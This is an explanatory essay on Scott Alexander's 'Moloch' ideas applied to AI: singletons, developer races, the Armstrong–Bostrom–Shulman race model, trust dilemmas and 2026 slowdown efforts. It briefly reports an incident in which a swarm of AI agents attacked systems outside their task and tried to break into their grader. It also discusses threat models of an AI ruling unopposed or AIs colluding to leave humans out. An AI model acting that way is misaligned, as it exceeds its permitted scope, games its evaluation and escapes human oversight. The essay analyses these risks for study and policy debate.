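Alexander's tradeoff between tyranny and failed coordination sets the risk of a Stalin against the traps that people fall into without central authority. (Writers on the metacrisis use the name "third attractor" for a future that escapes both.)

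Alexander also gives an argument for monarchy that he thinks people criticize unfairly. He writes that a monarch, unlike a politician or a company, has permanently won all competitions and can therefore change everyone else's incentives without having any himself. His example is Saudi Arabia, though he admits that the country then depends on one man's whims.

Saudi history doesn't support him. In 1964 King Saud's relatives deposed him in favour of his half-brother Faisal, and in 1975 a nephew shot Faisal dead. The software engineer Sean Goedecke objects that dictators always rely on an inner circle of generals and cronies. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith built a theory of politics on this point in *The Dictator's Handbook* (2011).

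Suppose a king has $100 million a year and needs five generals to stay in power. If he spends $40 million on hospitals, he can pay each general $12 million. A rival who would close the hospitals can offer each of them $20 million. The king has to give up the hospitals or risk his throne, the kind of choice a sole ruler was supposed to escape. Stalin also faced such a choice, or thought he did. His purges killed three of the five Soviet marshals in the late 1930s, which made him safer but weakened the army shortly before Germany invaded.

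This objection is good against kings but weak against the Gardener, because an AI that could run factories and armies with copies of itself wouldn't have to bribe any generals. It might be the first ruler to have won every competition. For the same reason, nobody could refuse its orders or overthrow it, whereas human tyrants have been limited by their need for other people.

### Agreements that leave rivals in place

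Premise 2 is too strong. On Alexander's polluted lake, 301 farms that made a binding agreement to filter would be better off than if everyone polluted, and they could tolerate the other 699 because those farms had no way to multiply or seize the group's ponds. Franklin's walled society would have no such protection from foreign armies. The success of a partial agreement therefore depends on whether outsiders can turn their advantage into the power to destroy it. Alexander writes that coordination works when the people coordinating have at least 51% of the force, a much easier condition to meet than having no rivals.

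The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025), in *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, stresses the difference between being more powerful than any other agent and being more powerful than all the others combined. If the strongest of five AIs has 30% of the power and the others have 17.5% each, it can beat any one of them, but any two together can resist it. Millidge thinks competition among rough equals therefore produces cooperation, and that much of human morality began as a way to keep allies and punish cheats. One reader replied that AIs might well develop trust and friendship with each other but leave people out.

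Alexander has since supported a plan that starts with an agreement between rivals. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), he recommends a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters around Daniel Kokotajlo. In the scenario, the United States and China take joint control of the supply of AI chips, move existing chips to data centres that both can inspect, and raise the permitted level of AI together. The plan does not require them to trust each other. The forecasters estimate that the two countries could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

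Even its supporters don't expect such an agreement to last forever. Alexander points to New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, which broke down in 2023 and expired in 2026. Technical progress also makes cheating easier. If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given AI every two years, 1.5% of today's chips could do in about 12 years what all of them can do now. In the scenario, governments therefore use the time to solve alignment. Around 2040, they give AIs the final say over matters such as launching nuclear weapons, while people continue to make policy.

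That ending is close to a singleton, and Alexander's goal has changed less than his plan for reaching it. People would have years to test the machines, and no company would have to win a race first. But the scenario assumes that America makes only good decisions. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a longer delay, possibly of decades, and concedes that enforcing it would create some opportunities for authoritarian rule. Treaties therefore also involve a tradeoff between tyranny and failed coordination, though a treaty can limit chips without controlling everything else.

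Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, and plex, a pseudonymous writer on AI safety, disagree about how much rivals would give up. In their dialogue, Tang argues that the ozone treaty set deadlines before substitutes for CFCs were ready and so forced companies to develop them. plex replies that nobody has ever held back a technology as valuable as AI, and that hiding a dangerous system is much easier than detecting one.

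Nuclear weapons are a partial counterexample. The number of warheads fell from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000 now without a world government, although no great power has given up its weapons entirely.

### Bargains between AIs

Powerful AIs might also divide what they would otherwise fight over. *Values handshakes*, an entry in LessWrong's guide to its own ideas, quotes an example from Alexander's later essay "The Hour I First Believed". An AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips meets one from the Andromeda galaxy that wants thumbtacks. If they fight, either could lose everything, and both would spend resources on weapons that they could have used to make paperclips or thumbtacks. They would do better to agree on a mixture of their goals.

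Let *p* be the paperclip AI's chance of winning a war, and *d* the fraction of everything that the war would destroy. On average, fighting would bring them:

- paperclip AI: *p*(1 − *d*)
- thumbtack AI: (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)

These add up to 1 − *d*, so peace leaves an extra *d* for them to share. If *p* is 60% and *d* is 20%, the paperclip AI can expect 48% of the universe from fighting and the thumbtack AI 32%. A peaceful split of 60% and 40% is better for both.

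Two AIs that merged their goals in this way would have formed a singleton by agreement. plex similarly interprets the Culture, the civilisation in Iain M. Banks's novels. Its machine Minds have different personalities but would unite against any Mind that turned cruel. Without that shared commitment, plex argues, Minds that used fewer resources to look after humans would gradually outcompete the rest. A rule that every ship must carry 100,000 people would only lead each Mind to use as few resources on them as possible.

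Bargains are harder when power is shifting. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a LessWrong post about the same US–China scenario, quotes the argument that a rising state can't bind its future self, so a declining rival may prefer to fight while it still can. Suppose the two AIs plan to divide the universe next year, when the paperclip AI's chance of winning will have risen to 90%. It could then expect 72% from a war, so it would leave the thumbtack AI at most 28%. The thumbtack AI can expect 32% by attacking now, so it will attack unless its rival can make a binding promise. AIs that can read each other's code might be able to make such promises, but the post notes that their power to enforce agreements will be weakest at the start, when the treaty most depends on it.

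Issa Rice raises another doubt in *The Hour I First Believed*, a page of notes on Alexander's essay. Two superintelligences might make a pact and leave the others out. People could easily be left out too, because the AIs needn't offer anything to a party that can't make trouble for them. To be included, people would have to own something the AIs needed or have an AI on their side.

With such an AI, they might do surprisingly well. Bostrom suggested setting aside one galaxy for people, and Alexander thought competition would never leave them even that. If their AI had 1% of the power and secured 1% of the galaxies, they would have far more. It could also gather resources by the same methods as its rivals and spend them on art and love later. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls this strategy-stealing. So if people learned to align an AI well enough to trust it as a Gardener, they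 would have less need of one, because they could also build strong competitors that shared their values. But their AI couldn't copy its rivals perfectly, because people need food and clean air in the meantime, and a rival that didn't care about them could release a plague.

### Competition inside a singleton

Goedecke doubts that developers are building a single ruling mind. In Isaac Asimov's story "The Last Question", one computer grows until it spans the universe. Today's language models instead run as thousands of copies at once, because hardware limits how large one model can be but makes extra copies easy to run. Goedecke argues that copies with separate tasks will have the same reasons to defect as people do, and that greater intelligence won't remove those reasons.

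Copies could avoid the problem if they cared about the same result. If each suspect in the prisoner's dilemma cared only about the total time the two served, silence would be the better choice whatever the other did. Two copies that wanted more paperclips in the world, and didn't care which of them made them, would be in this position. Goedecke thinks developers are moving in another direction. They make each agent better at its own conversation, and when agents do work together, one usually gives orders to the others.

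A shared goal would also have to last. Millidge points out that empires stopped growing partly because a pharaoh had to send out generals who might want the throne. An AI could send copies of itself, but Millidge worries about "mind cancer", in which parts of a large mind begin to reproduce for their own benefit. Distance would make this harder to control. A round-trip message to Alpha Centauri would take almost nine years, so a colony there would have to make most decisions alone. If each new colony had a 1% chance of drifting from the original goal, the chance that at least one colony in a chain of 100 drifted would be about 63%.

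None of this rules out a singleton. Countries contain thousands of competing firms, and a singleton could likewise allow competition as long as it could keep the results within limits. Bostrom thinks it could change which traits lead to success, so that minds that kept a love of music did as well as those that gave it up. But it would have to keep doing this, whereas Alexander's picture of a Gardener that kills Moloch once and for all suggests the job would end.

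### The wish for total control

Carlsmith is uneasy about wanting a Gardener at all. His essay "When 'yang' goes wrong" (2024) borrows the Chinese terms yang, for active control, and yin, for letting things be. People who distrust nature, markets and evolution as deeply as Alexander does can easily come to want control of everything. Carlsmith notices that they then start to resemble the machines they fear. A paperclip maker is frightening partly because it wants every galaxy for its own purposes. Yudkowsky would like the galaxies too, to fill them with creatures who look around in wonder, so on this view the machine's only real fault is that it wants the wrong things.

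Most people worry when they hear that someone is trying to take control, even if that person claims to mean well. Carlsmith thinks this suspicion reflects hard experience, much of it from the twentieth century, and that traditions of individual rights, pluralism and checks and balances grew partly from such lessons. These lessons are easy to forget when the world seems to contain only competing goals and the power behind them.

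Carlsmith also supplies much of the defence. Someone who would accept power if it were legitimate and harmed nobody is very different from someone trying to become a dictator. He thinks governments are right to ban homemade bioweapons and regulate nuclear weapons, and that people should accept the conclusion if the same reasoning applies to AI. But he worries about how much power this would take. Yudkowsky illustrates what might be needed to prevent a catastrophe with a machine that could burn all the world's GPUs, the chips developers use to train AI, though he doesn't advocate doing this. Carlsmith asks what else someone with that power could do.

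### A single point of failure

A Gardener could also go wrong by accident. Bostrom warns that if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with it. When one country adopts a ruinous economic system today, its people can emigrate or imitate their neighbours, and other countries can overtake it. None of these remedies would work under a bad singleton, which might last forever if its surveillance were good enough.

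In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) raise a related objection to relying on one aligned system. If that system's alignment is slightly wrong, or the world changes in ways its training didn't cover, there is no second system to catch the mistake. By "solipsistic" they mean that developers train an AI as though the rest of the world won't react to it. People do react, so the harder an AI exploits patterns in old data, the faster those patterns disappear. They doubt that greater intelligence would solve this, because people also respond to predictions. For instance, once traders know about a pattern in share prices, they trade on it until it disappears.

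Defenders of a single system reply that several AIs can race, collude or deadlock, and that one well-aligned machine is easier to check than many. Some of the paper's own examples support their case. Pricing programs can learn to keep prices high, and automated trading was involved in the Flash Crash of 2010. Both are cases of harm from several systems reacting to each other. Trivedi and colleagues answer that a single machine will also have to operate among people, institutions and other programs that adapt to it. This is true of any AI that a company is likely to release soon. A Gardener with complete control could prevent people from adapting, but it would then be the kind of ruler that Carlsmith fears.

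Whether several AIs are safer than one depends on whether the good ones can restrain a bad one. Suppose each AI has a 10% chance of a dangerous flaw, independent of the others except in the last row.

| Arrangement | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| One AI in charge | 10% |
| Three AIs, any two of which can stop the third | 2.8% |
| Three AIs, any one of which can ruin everything | 27.1% |
| Three AIs that share the same flaw or have none | 10% |

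Defenders of a singleton have the better argument if attack is much easier than defence, as it might be with engineered plagues, but not if alliances can contain an attacker. A singleton could also use the safest arrangement in the table, since Bostrom's definition allows it to consist of several minds that check one another. These checks would help much less if developers trained all the minds in the same way and gave them the same flaw.

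### Could one project get far enough ahead?

Premise 4 was in dispute before Alexander wrote his essay. *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* (Hanson 2011) describes a debate on whether the first to set off an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of the world than the pioneers of farming and industry had. Yudkowsky argued that they would, but Hanson disagreed. Britain industrialised first, but it produced only about 9% of the world's output in 1870, by Angus Maddison's estimates, because other countries copied its machines.

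A lead in AI might be different because growth could be much faster. If two projects grow at the same rate but one starts a time *L* earlier, it will have 2^(*L*/*D*) times the other's capacity, where *D* is the time their capacity takes to double.

| Lead | Doubling every year | Doubling every month | Doubling every week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.06 times | 2 times | about 20 times |
| 6 months | 1.4 times | 64 times | about 67 million times |

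In late 2026 no developer is known to be far ahead. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have models near the frontier, and the best Chinese models are some months behind. Companies keep some of their strongest systems private, so one of them could have a larger lead than is publicly known. But the visible situation is close to the one Alexander feared in 2014, when he wrote that humanity would be "super-doomed" if several competitors set off an intelligence explosion at once.

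A small lead could still become decisive if growth were fast enough, but nobody knows whether it will be. Nicholas Bloom and other economists found that doubling the density of computer chips took about 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s, which suggests that each improvement gets harder. AI systems could do the extra research, but rivals could catch up by stealing or copying the leader's methods.

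The speed of improvement that would let one project win would also leave its builders less time to make sure the AI shared human values. If a developer had a one-month lead and its AI doubled in capacity every week, it would have about four weeks to check the AI's values before rivals reached the same starting point.

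## Races to build advanced AI

A developer that is a month ahead of its rivals can spend that month checking its AI for safety or extending its lead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this choice. The model fits Alexander's principle about trading values for advantage, with safety as the value that competitors give up. Under some conditions, however, no developer in the model gives up any safety.

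### The race model

Several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is:

*c* − *s*

The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, so only the winner's precautions matter. A disaster is worth 0 to every team. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each of the others, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

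The number *μ* sets how much capability matters compared with recklessness. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, which is a small gain if capabilities range from 0 to 10 but outweighs any difference in capability if they range from 0 to 0.1.

Suppose no team knows how capable anybody is, including itself. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, when researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. All *n* teams then choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning, rather than letting a rival win, is worth *se* to it, so it gains *εse*/*μ*. But it might have won anyway, and in that case its AI is now slightly more dangerous, which costs it *ε*/*n* on average. Teams stop cutting safety when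 the gain equals the cost:

*s* = *μ*/(*en*)

If *μ* is at least *en*, the teams take complete precautions. If *μ* and *e* are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and run a 50% risk of disaster, while five teams choose 0.2 and run an 80% risk.

The two-team case is a collective action failure. Each team wins half the time, and its AI works half the time, so the race is worth 0.25 to each. If both took complete precautions, each would still win half the time, and the race would be worth 0.5 to each. But a team that expected its rival to take complete precautions would do best to cut its own safety level to about 0.82, which would raise its expected payoff to about 0.54. If *μ* is 2 instead of 1, a team no longer gains by cutting safety in this way, and two teams that hate each other both take complete precautions.

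The result depends on what the teams know about their own and each other's capabilities. If each team knows only its own capability, stronger teams take more care than weaker ones. A team with capability *x* chooses a safety level of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the strongest team always wins, but its lead over the second team limits how much safety it chooses. With a lead of *Δ*, it chooses a safety level of *Δ*/*e*, again up to 1. The table gives the chance of disaster for a few settings, calculated from the model's formulas.

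| Teams | Enmity *e* | Range of capability *μ* | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 4% | 27% |

More enmity never makes the race safer, and more teams usually make it more dangerous. In the last two rows, however, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 5% to 4% when each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to come first out of five. The race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Whether it is safer for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on the other numbers, as the first two rows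 show.

The companies building AI today are much closer to the last column than researchers were in 2013, because they release products that rivals can test. Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams, building trust between them, and favouring lines of research where taking risks does little to speed up progress. Secrecy about capabilities would also help, though they note that it makes trust harder to build. By contrast, sharing information about safety, which their model leaves out, could reduce the danger, because a team that can inspect its rival's precautions has less reason to fear that the rival is cutting them.

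The model also assumes that every team knows exactly how much risk it is taking. Real teams may believe their AI is safer than it is, in which case they would cut more precautions than the formula predicts.

### Is it a prisoner's dilemma?

For two rival powers that can each hold back or race, the choice might look like this, with A's payoff first and higher numbers better:

| | B holds back | B races |
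|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Let *q* be the chance, in A's opinion, that B will hold back. Holding back brings A an average of 4*q*. Racing brings 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + *q*. So holding back is at least as good when:

4*q* ≥ 2 + *q*, so *q* ≥ 2/3

If each side is at least two-thirds sure that the other will hold back, both can do so, and neither has a reason to start racing. If they are less sure, both race. Political scientists call this a trust dilemma. It resembles an arms race in which both countries arm only out of fear.

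If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, racing brings A 2 + 3*q*, which is more than the 4*q* from holding back, even if B is certain to hold back. This makes the game a prisoner's dilemma, and more trust doesn't help. The trust required rises steeply between these two cases. If racing alone is worth 3.5, A has to be 80% sure that B will hold back, and if it is worth 4, A has to be certain.

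So the dispute is about how good it would be to be the only power that builds a superintelligence. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) think it would be worse than joint restraint. They are answering calls, including one in November 2024 from a commission advising Congress, for an American crash programme like the one that produced the atomic bomb. They accept two assumptions behind such calls: that the first state with a superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care above all about their own survival. They argue that a state which believes both should be afraid to race.

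A racing state's rivals would see its project as a threat to their existence, because a decisive advantage means being able to overcome their nuclear deterrent. They might attack its data centres and chip factories before it finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons to try to keep the war small. The state would avoid this only if its rivals didn't understand the stakes, didn't find out about the project, or expected to win the race themselves. Katzke and Futerman reply that ignorance of the stakes contradicts the second assumption, that a project of this size would be very hard to hide, and that rivals who expect to win may be right.

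A state that built AI capable of giving it a decisive military advantage might still lose control of it. A system able to defeat a great power's armed forces would also threaten its owner's survival, and control is likely to be hardest during the sudden leap in ability that a decisive advantage requires. If the state kept control, the few people in command of the system would have enormous power over their own country, probably too much for democratic checks to contain.

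The first two dangers are good reasons for caution, but the third may not deter anyone, because the leaders who decide whether to race are among the people who might gain that power. A government that thinks engineers can handle the control problem could still prefer racing alone to joint restraint, in which case it is playing the second game whatever its rivals think.

Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, argues that AI developers are in that second game. In Dasdan's account, a situation is a "structural tragedy" if it meets five conditions:

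1. There are many independent actors.
2. Each chooses between two actions, and one of them harms the others.
3. The harmful action pays better whatever the others do.
4. Everyone would be better off if nobody chose it.
5. Agreements not to choose it are hard to enforce.

Dasdan's first example is working hours. Output per hour has risen about eightfold since 1930, when the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted a 15-hour week, yet people work about twice that. A firm that used its gains to shorten the week would lose to one that used them to produce more. Dasdan thinks the same conditions apply to AI more severely, and that AI is harder to restrain than nuclear, biological or chemical weapons were. The same systems have civilian and military uses, newcomers can enter more easily, and inspectors would struggle to check who was complying. Dasdan cites the war in Ukraine as evidence that competition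 overwhelms talk of restraint. Both sides there went from dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years.

The argument depends on the third condition, and Dasdan's own list of cases casts some doubt on how strictly the framework applies it. The list includes bank runs, but in the standard economic model a bank run is a trust dilemma. A depositor who expects everyone else to leave their money in the bank has no reason to take hers out, so withdrawing isn't always the better choice. The drone war is also a weak test, since two armies already fighting have far less to gain from mutual restraint than two governments at peace.

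Companies may nevertheless be in a situation closer to Dasdan's game than states are. A state that loses control of a superintelligence suffers the damage at home. A company's owners would collect much of the profit from winning but share the damage from a disaster with the rest of the world. That makes racing alone more attractive to them, even if they fully understand the risk.

The two papers also disagree about inspection, which may matter more than which game describes the race. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI, so that each side could check on the other. If they are wrong, even a trust dilemma ends in a race, because neither side can be confident enough that its rival is holding back. In the second game, preventing a race also requires a penalty for racing, like the one for polluting on Alexander's lake. If racing alone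 has a payoff of 5, a penalty that is sure to be imposed would have to be greater than 2.

Their expectation looks shakier now than it did in 2024. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, reports that progress has sped up drastically since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI. He says this is happening across the industry. An inspector looking for a superintelligence project would therefore have to search the companies that sell chatbots and coding tools.

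### Does talk of a race create one?

Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race could do harm even if no race was under way. It could frighten rivals into starting one, encourage developers to skimp on safety and make cooperation look naive. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, co-founder of AI Impacts, objected that people assumed an arms race without working out the payoffs. There is no advantage in being first to build a technology that would kill whoever built it. Grace also listed valuable or tempting technologies that people had held back, such as human cloning.

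Governments have been wrong about a race before. In 1960 John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. By the autumn of 1961, satellite photographs had convinced American intelligence that the Soviets had very few intercontinental missiles and that the United States was ahead. The United States still built a thousand Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union then expanded its own force.

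The charge that talk can create a race fits the trust dilemma but not the prisoner's dilemma, where both sides would race anyway. In a trust dilemma, a few alarming speeches could lower each side's confidence in the other from 70% to 60%, and both would then race although neither wanted to. Talk can also increase enmity, which raises the risk of disaster in the race model. For five teams that don't know anyone's capability, including their own, and a *μ* of 2, the risk is 20% when enmity (*e*) is 0.5 and 60% when it is 1.

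Talk of a race can serve as an excuse in either game. An executive who says that competition leaves no choice admits the danger while disclaiming responsibility for it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but points out that Amodei's company is winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf insists that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, since regulation changes what the market rewards, and sees no reason to let the industry regulate itself. An earlier essay by Amodei describes the trillions of dollars at stake as a trap. Quartz interpreted that essay as partly a positioning statement.

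Defenders of the companies can answer that the pressure is real, whoever benefits from mentioning it. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published in July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow down together. Many of them presumably own shares in their employers, so they have a financial interest, but people looking only for an excuse probably wouldn't ask for limits on their own work.

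Even when competitive pressure is real, it excuses only what it forces a company to do. It may explain why a developer won't stop training new models while its rivals carry on, but not why it would hide an accident or lobby against inspections that would apply to everyone. Paying for the inspectors would be better evidence that a company is willing to stop than saying so. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's proposal to slow down, but any player in a prisoner's dilemma wants the others to hold back, whether or not it would do so itself.

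### Tegmark and the pause letter

The people who brought Moloch into this argument mostly blamed the system rather than the executives. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit whose president is the physicist Max Tegmark, published an open letter headed "Pause Giant AI Experiments". It asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model, for six months. The letter said the pause should be public and verifiable, and that governments should impose one if the laboratories didn't act quickly.

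The letter doesn't mention Moloch, but Tegmark did soon afterwards in an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. The interview notes linked to Alexander's essay. According to *Max Tegmark on Existential Risk and a Moratorium on Artificial Intelligence Training*, a forum post about the interview, Tegmark discussed the "temptations of Moloch" for people who develop AI and other risky technologies, such as social networks. He used the name more narrowly than Alexander, for a few companies that would like to slow down and can't, while Alexander also applied it to rats, cancer cells and the gradual loss of every human value.

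More than 30,000 people signed the letter, including Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, but no pause followed. Six months later, Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that this didn't surprise him, and that executives hadn't stopped because they were locked in a "race to the bottom". Albergotti (2023) noted in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* that companies and consumers had by then sped up their adoption of AI.

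The letter was a reasonable way to approach a trust dilemma, since it asked everyone to stop at the same time and in public. But most signatories had no laboratory to pause, and those who did made no binding promise. Musk had registered a new AI company, xAI, that month. A conditional pledge of the kind Yudkowsky recommends, binding each laboratory only if all the others signed, would have revealed more about who really wanted to stop.

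Some AI developers probably didn't want a pause. In 2026, Amodei wrote that a pause had "made little sense" in 2023 because the models were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of later ones, and compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. A multipolar trap requires the parties to prefer the alternative, which here was a pause, so an executive who believed this at the time wasn't trapped into rejecting the letter calling for one. Competition may have kept other companies going.

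On 29 September 2026, the Future of Life Institute released *Visualizing Moloch*, a podcast episode with Tom Cozens about a short film on the AI race. The heads of several companies in the race were at the White House that day.

### Slowing down in late 2026

Amodei's September essay had appeared about two weeks earlier. Amodei was worried by the speed of progress and by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program that graded them. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. The essay proposes three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators about as much access as employees have. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from governments where the law prevents such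 agreements. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new term for all AI. The companies agreed that developers of the most advanced models should have four layers of control: safeguards during training and use, an internal team to check the safeguards, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board to oversee the rest. They also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

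The accord creates no legal duties. President Trump called it morally binding and said that the companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while the president's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. That same week, according to Basu, OpenAI launched a range of products meant to let AI act more independently and was reportedly trying to raise at least $30 billion. In its leaked prospectus, Anthropic set out a path to a value of more than $2 trillion and warned investors that its technology might endanger humanity's existence.

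The accord could make each developer more careful, but it does little to change their incentives to race. It doesn't limit how fast they develop AI, it has no penalty for leaving, and no Chinese company signed it. Each company's auditors report to a committee of its own board, so rivals may not learn what they find. Still, a stricter agreement would need regular meetings and outside auditors, and the companies accepted both even though no ruler or singleton forced them to.

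Two months later, Anthropic slowed down slightly on its own. Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had put off training its next model, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the details of the delay, which would last at least six weeks, from November to January, and give the company time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. No accident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

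Read strictly, Alexander's principle implies that a company that did this would lose its place. Amodei thinks there is also a "race to the top", in which good practices spread because they attract people. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This could work for practices that are easy to adopt and visible. It is less likely to work for a long delay, during which rivals could hire the same people to work on a better model. Amodei also admits that the method works best for the company in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up everyone else.

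The delay seems to give the world very little extra time, and its cost to Anthropic is unclear. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though the forecasters suspect that this is slightly too low. Anthropic delayed one training run and didn't stop its research. A six-week product delay could still hurt its sales, so Amodei may be right that the delay is substantial for the company.

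Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones. Amodei would like the law to require 60 to 90 days. Forecasts from the AI Futures Project's model suggest that such waits would do more than the training delay if companies kept them up for years, or for however long the acceleration lasts:

| Measure | Lifland's estimate of the delay | Gould and Bostock's estimate |
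|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities | – |
| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks until AI research runs without people, about 4 weeks until AI can do nearly all office work | 37 days until superintelligence |
| 60-day wait (60–90 days for Lifland) | about 2 months and 3.5–5 months | 126 days until superintelligence |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, explain that the effect is so small because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse, while the newest one waits. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but even the longer wait would provide only about a third of a year. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared the September plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading the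 sequel, he changed the slower speed from 50 to 85 km/h in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026).

These figures come from a model of how AI speeds up its own development, and nobody has been able to test that model against a completed example. But they agree with what the race model implies about close competitors. A leader that is a few months ahead can give up a few days, and perhaps a few weeks, without much danger, but it can't give up years even if its chief executive wants to.

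Amodei also has reasons besides competition to keep building AI. The November essay rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", citing AI's benefits, Amodei's belief that people can build it safely, and the danger that authoritarian states will build it first. So Amodei might not give a joint halt the highest payoff in the table, even if every rival offered one, and better coordination wouldn't settle the disagreement over whether a halt is best.

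Lifland would give it a much higher payoff. The AI Futures Project thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. The group wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the offer is serious. If the talks failed and China was clearly determined to race, the companies would resume work, going as slowly as they could without losing.

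## Gradual disempowerment and harm without a culprit

An agreement between AI developers can limit how quickly AI improves, but it doesn't determine how much work companies and governments hand over to the AI they already have. Those decisions could cause people to lose control of their societies even if every machine did what its owner asked. "Meditations on Moloch" already contains the core of this worry in a story about coffee.

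### The coffee plantation

Alexander imagines a plantation in Ethiopia that grows coffee for Americans. It competes with other plantations to survive, and its owner would sacrifice almost anything for a small advantage. But if the coffee gets much worse, Americans won't buy it, and if the pay gets much worse, Ethiopians won't pick it. So the owner looks for cheap ways to please both groups, whether or not he cares about either. Alexander calls this restraint utility maximization.

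He then takes away the owner's reasons one at a time. A new pesticide raises the yield but makes coffee drinkers ill without their knowledge. A baby boom leaves five people competing for each job, so the owner can cut wages. Finally, somebody invents a robot that picks coffee better and more cheaply than people, and the owner dismisses all the pickers. A rare bird that nests on the land never had any protection, because neither the buyers nor the pickers would leave over it.

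The robot can hurt pickers even before it replaces them, because it limits what they can earn. If a robot picks coffee for 10 cents a kilo and a person picks 50 kilos a day, an owner who wants the highest profit won't pay that person more than $5 a day. If the robot's costs halve, the limit falls to $2.50. Displaced workers have usually found other work, so the harm from automating one plantation is local. The example applies to the whole economy only if machines can do the other jobs too.

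### An economy with no customers

Alexander took the idea that far in *Ascended Economy?* (2016). He describes a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers want to support their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and its customers want to drive their children to football practice. The company replaces the inventor, the workers and the executive with software and robots because each replacement is more profitable. An automated fund buys the shares. Eventually the batteries go into lorries that carry materials between other automated companies, and the economy keeps growing although it no longer serves anybody.

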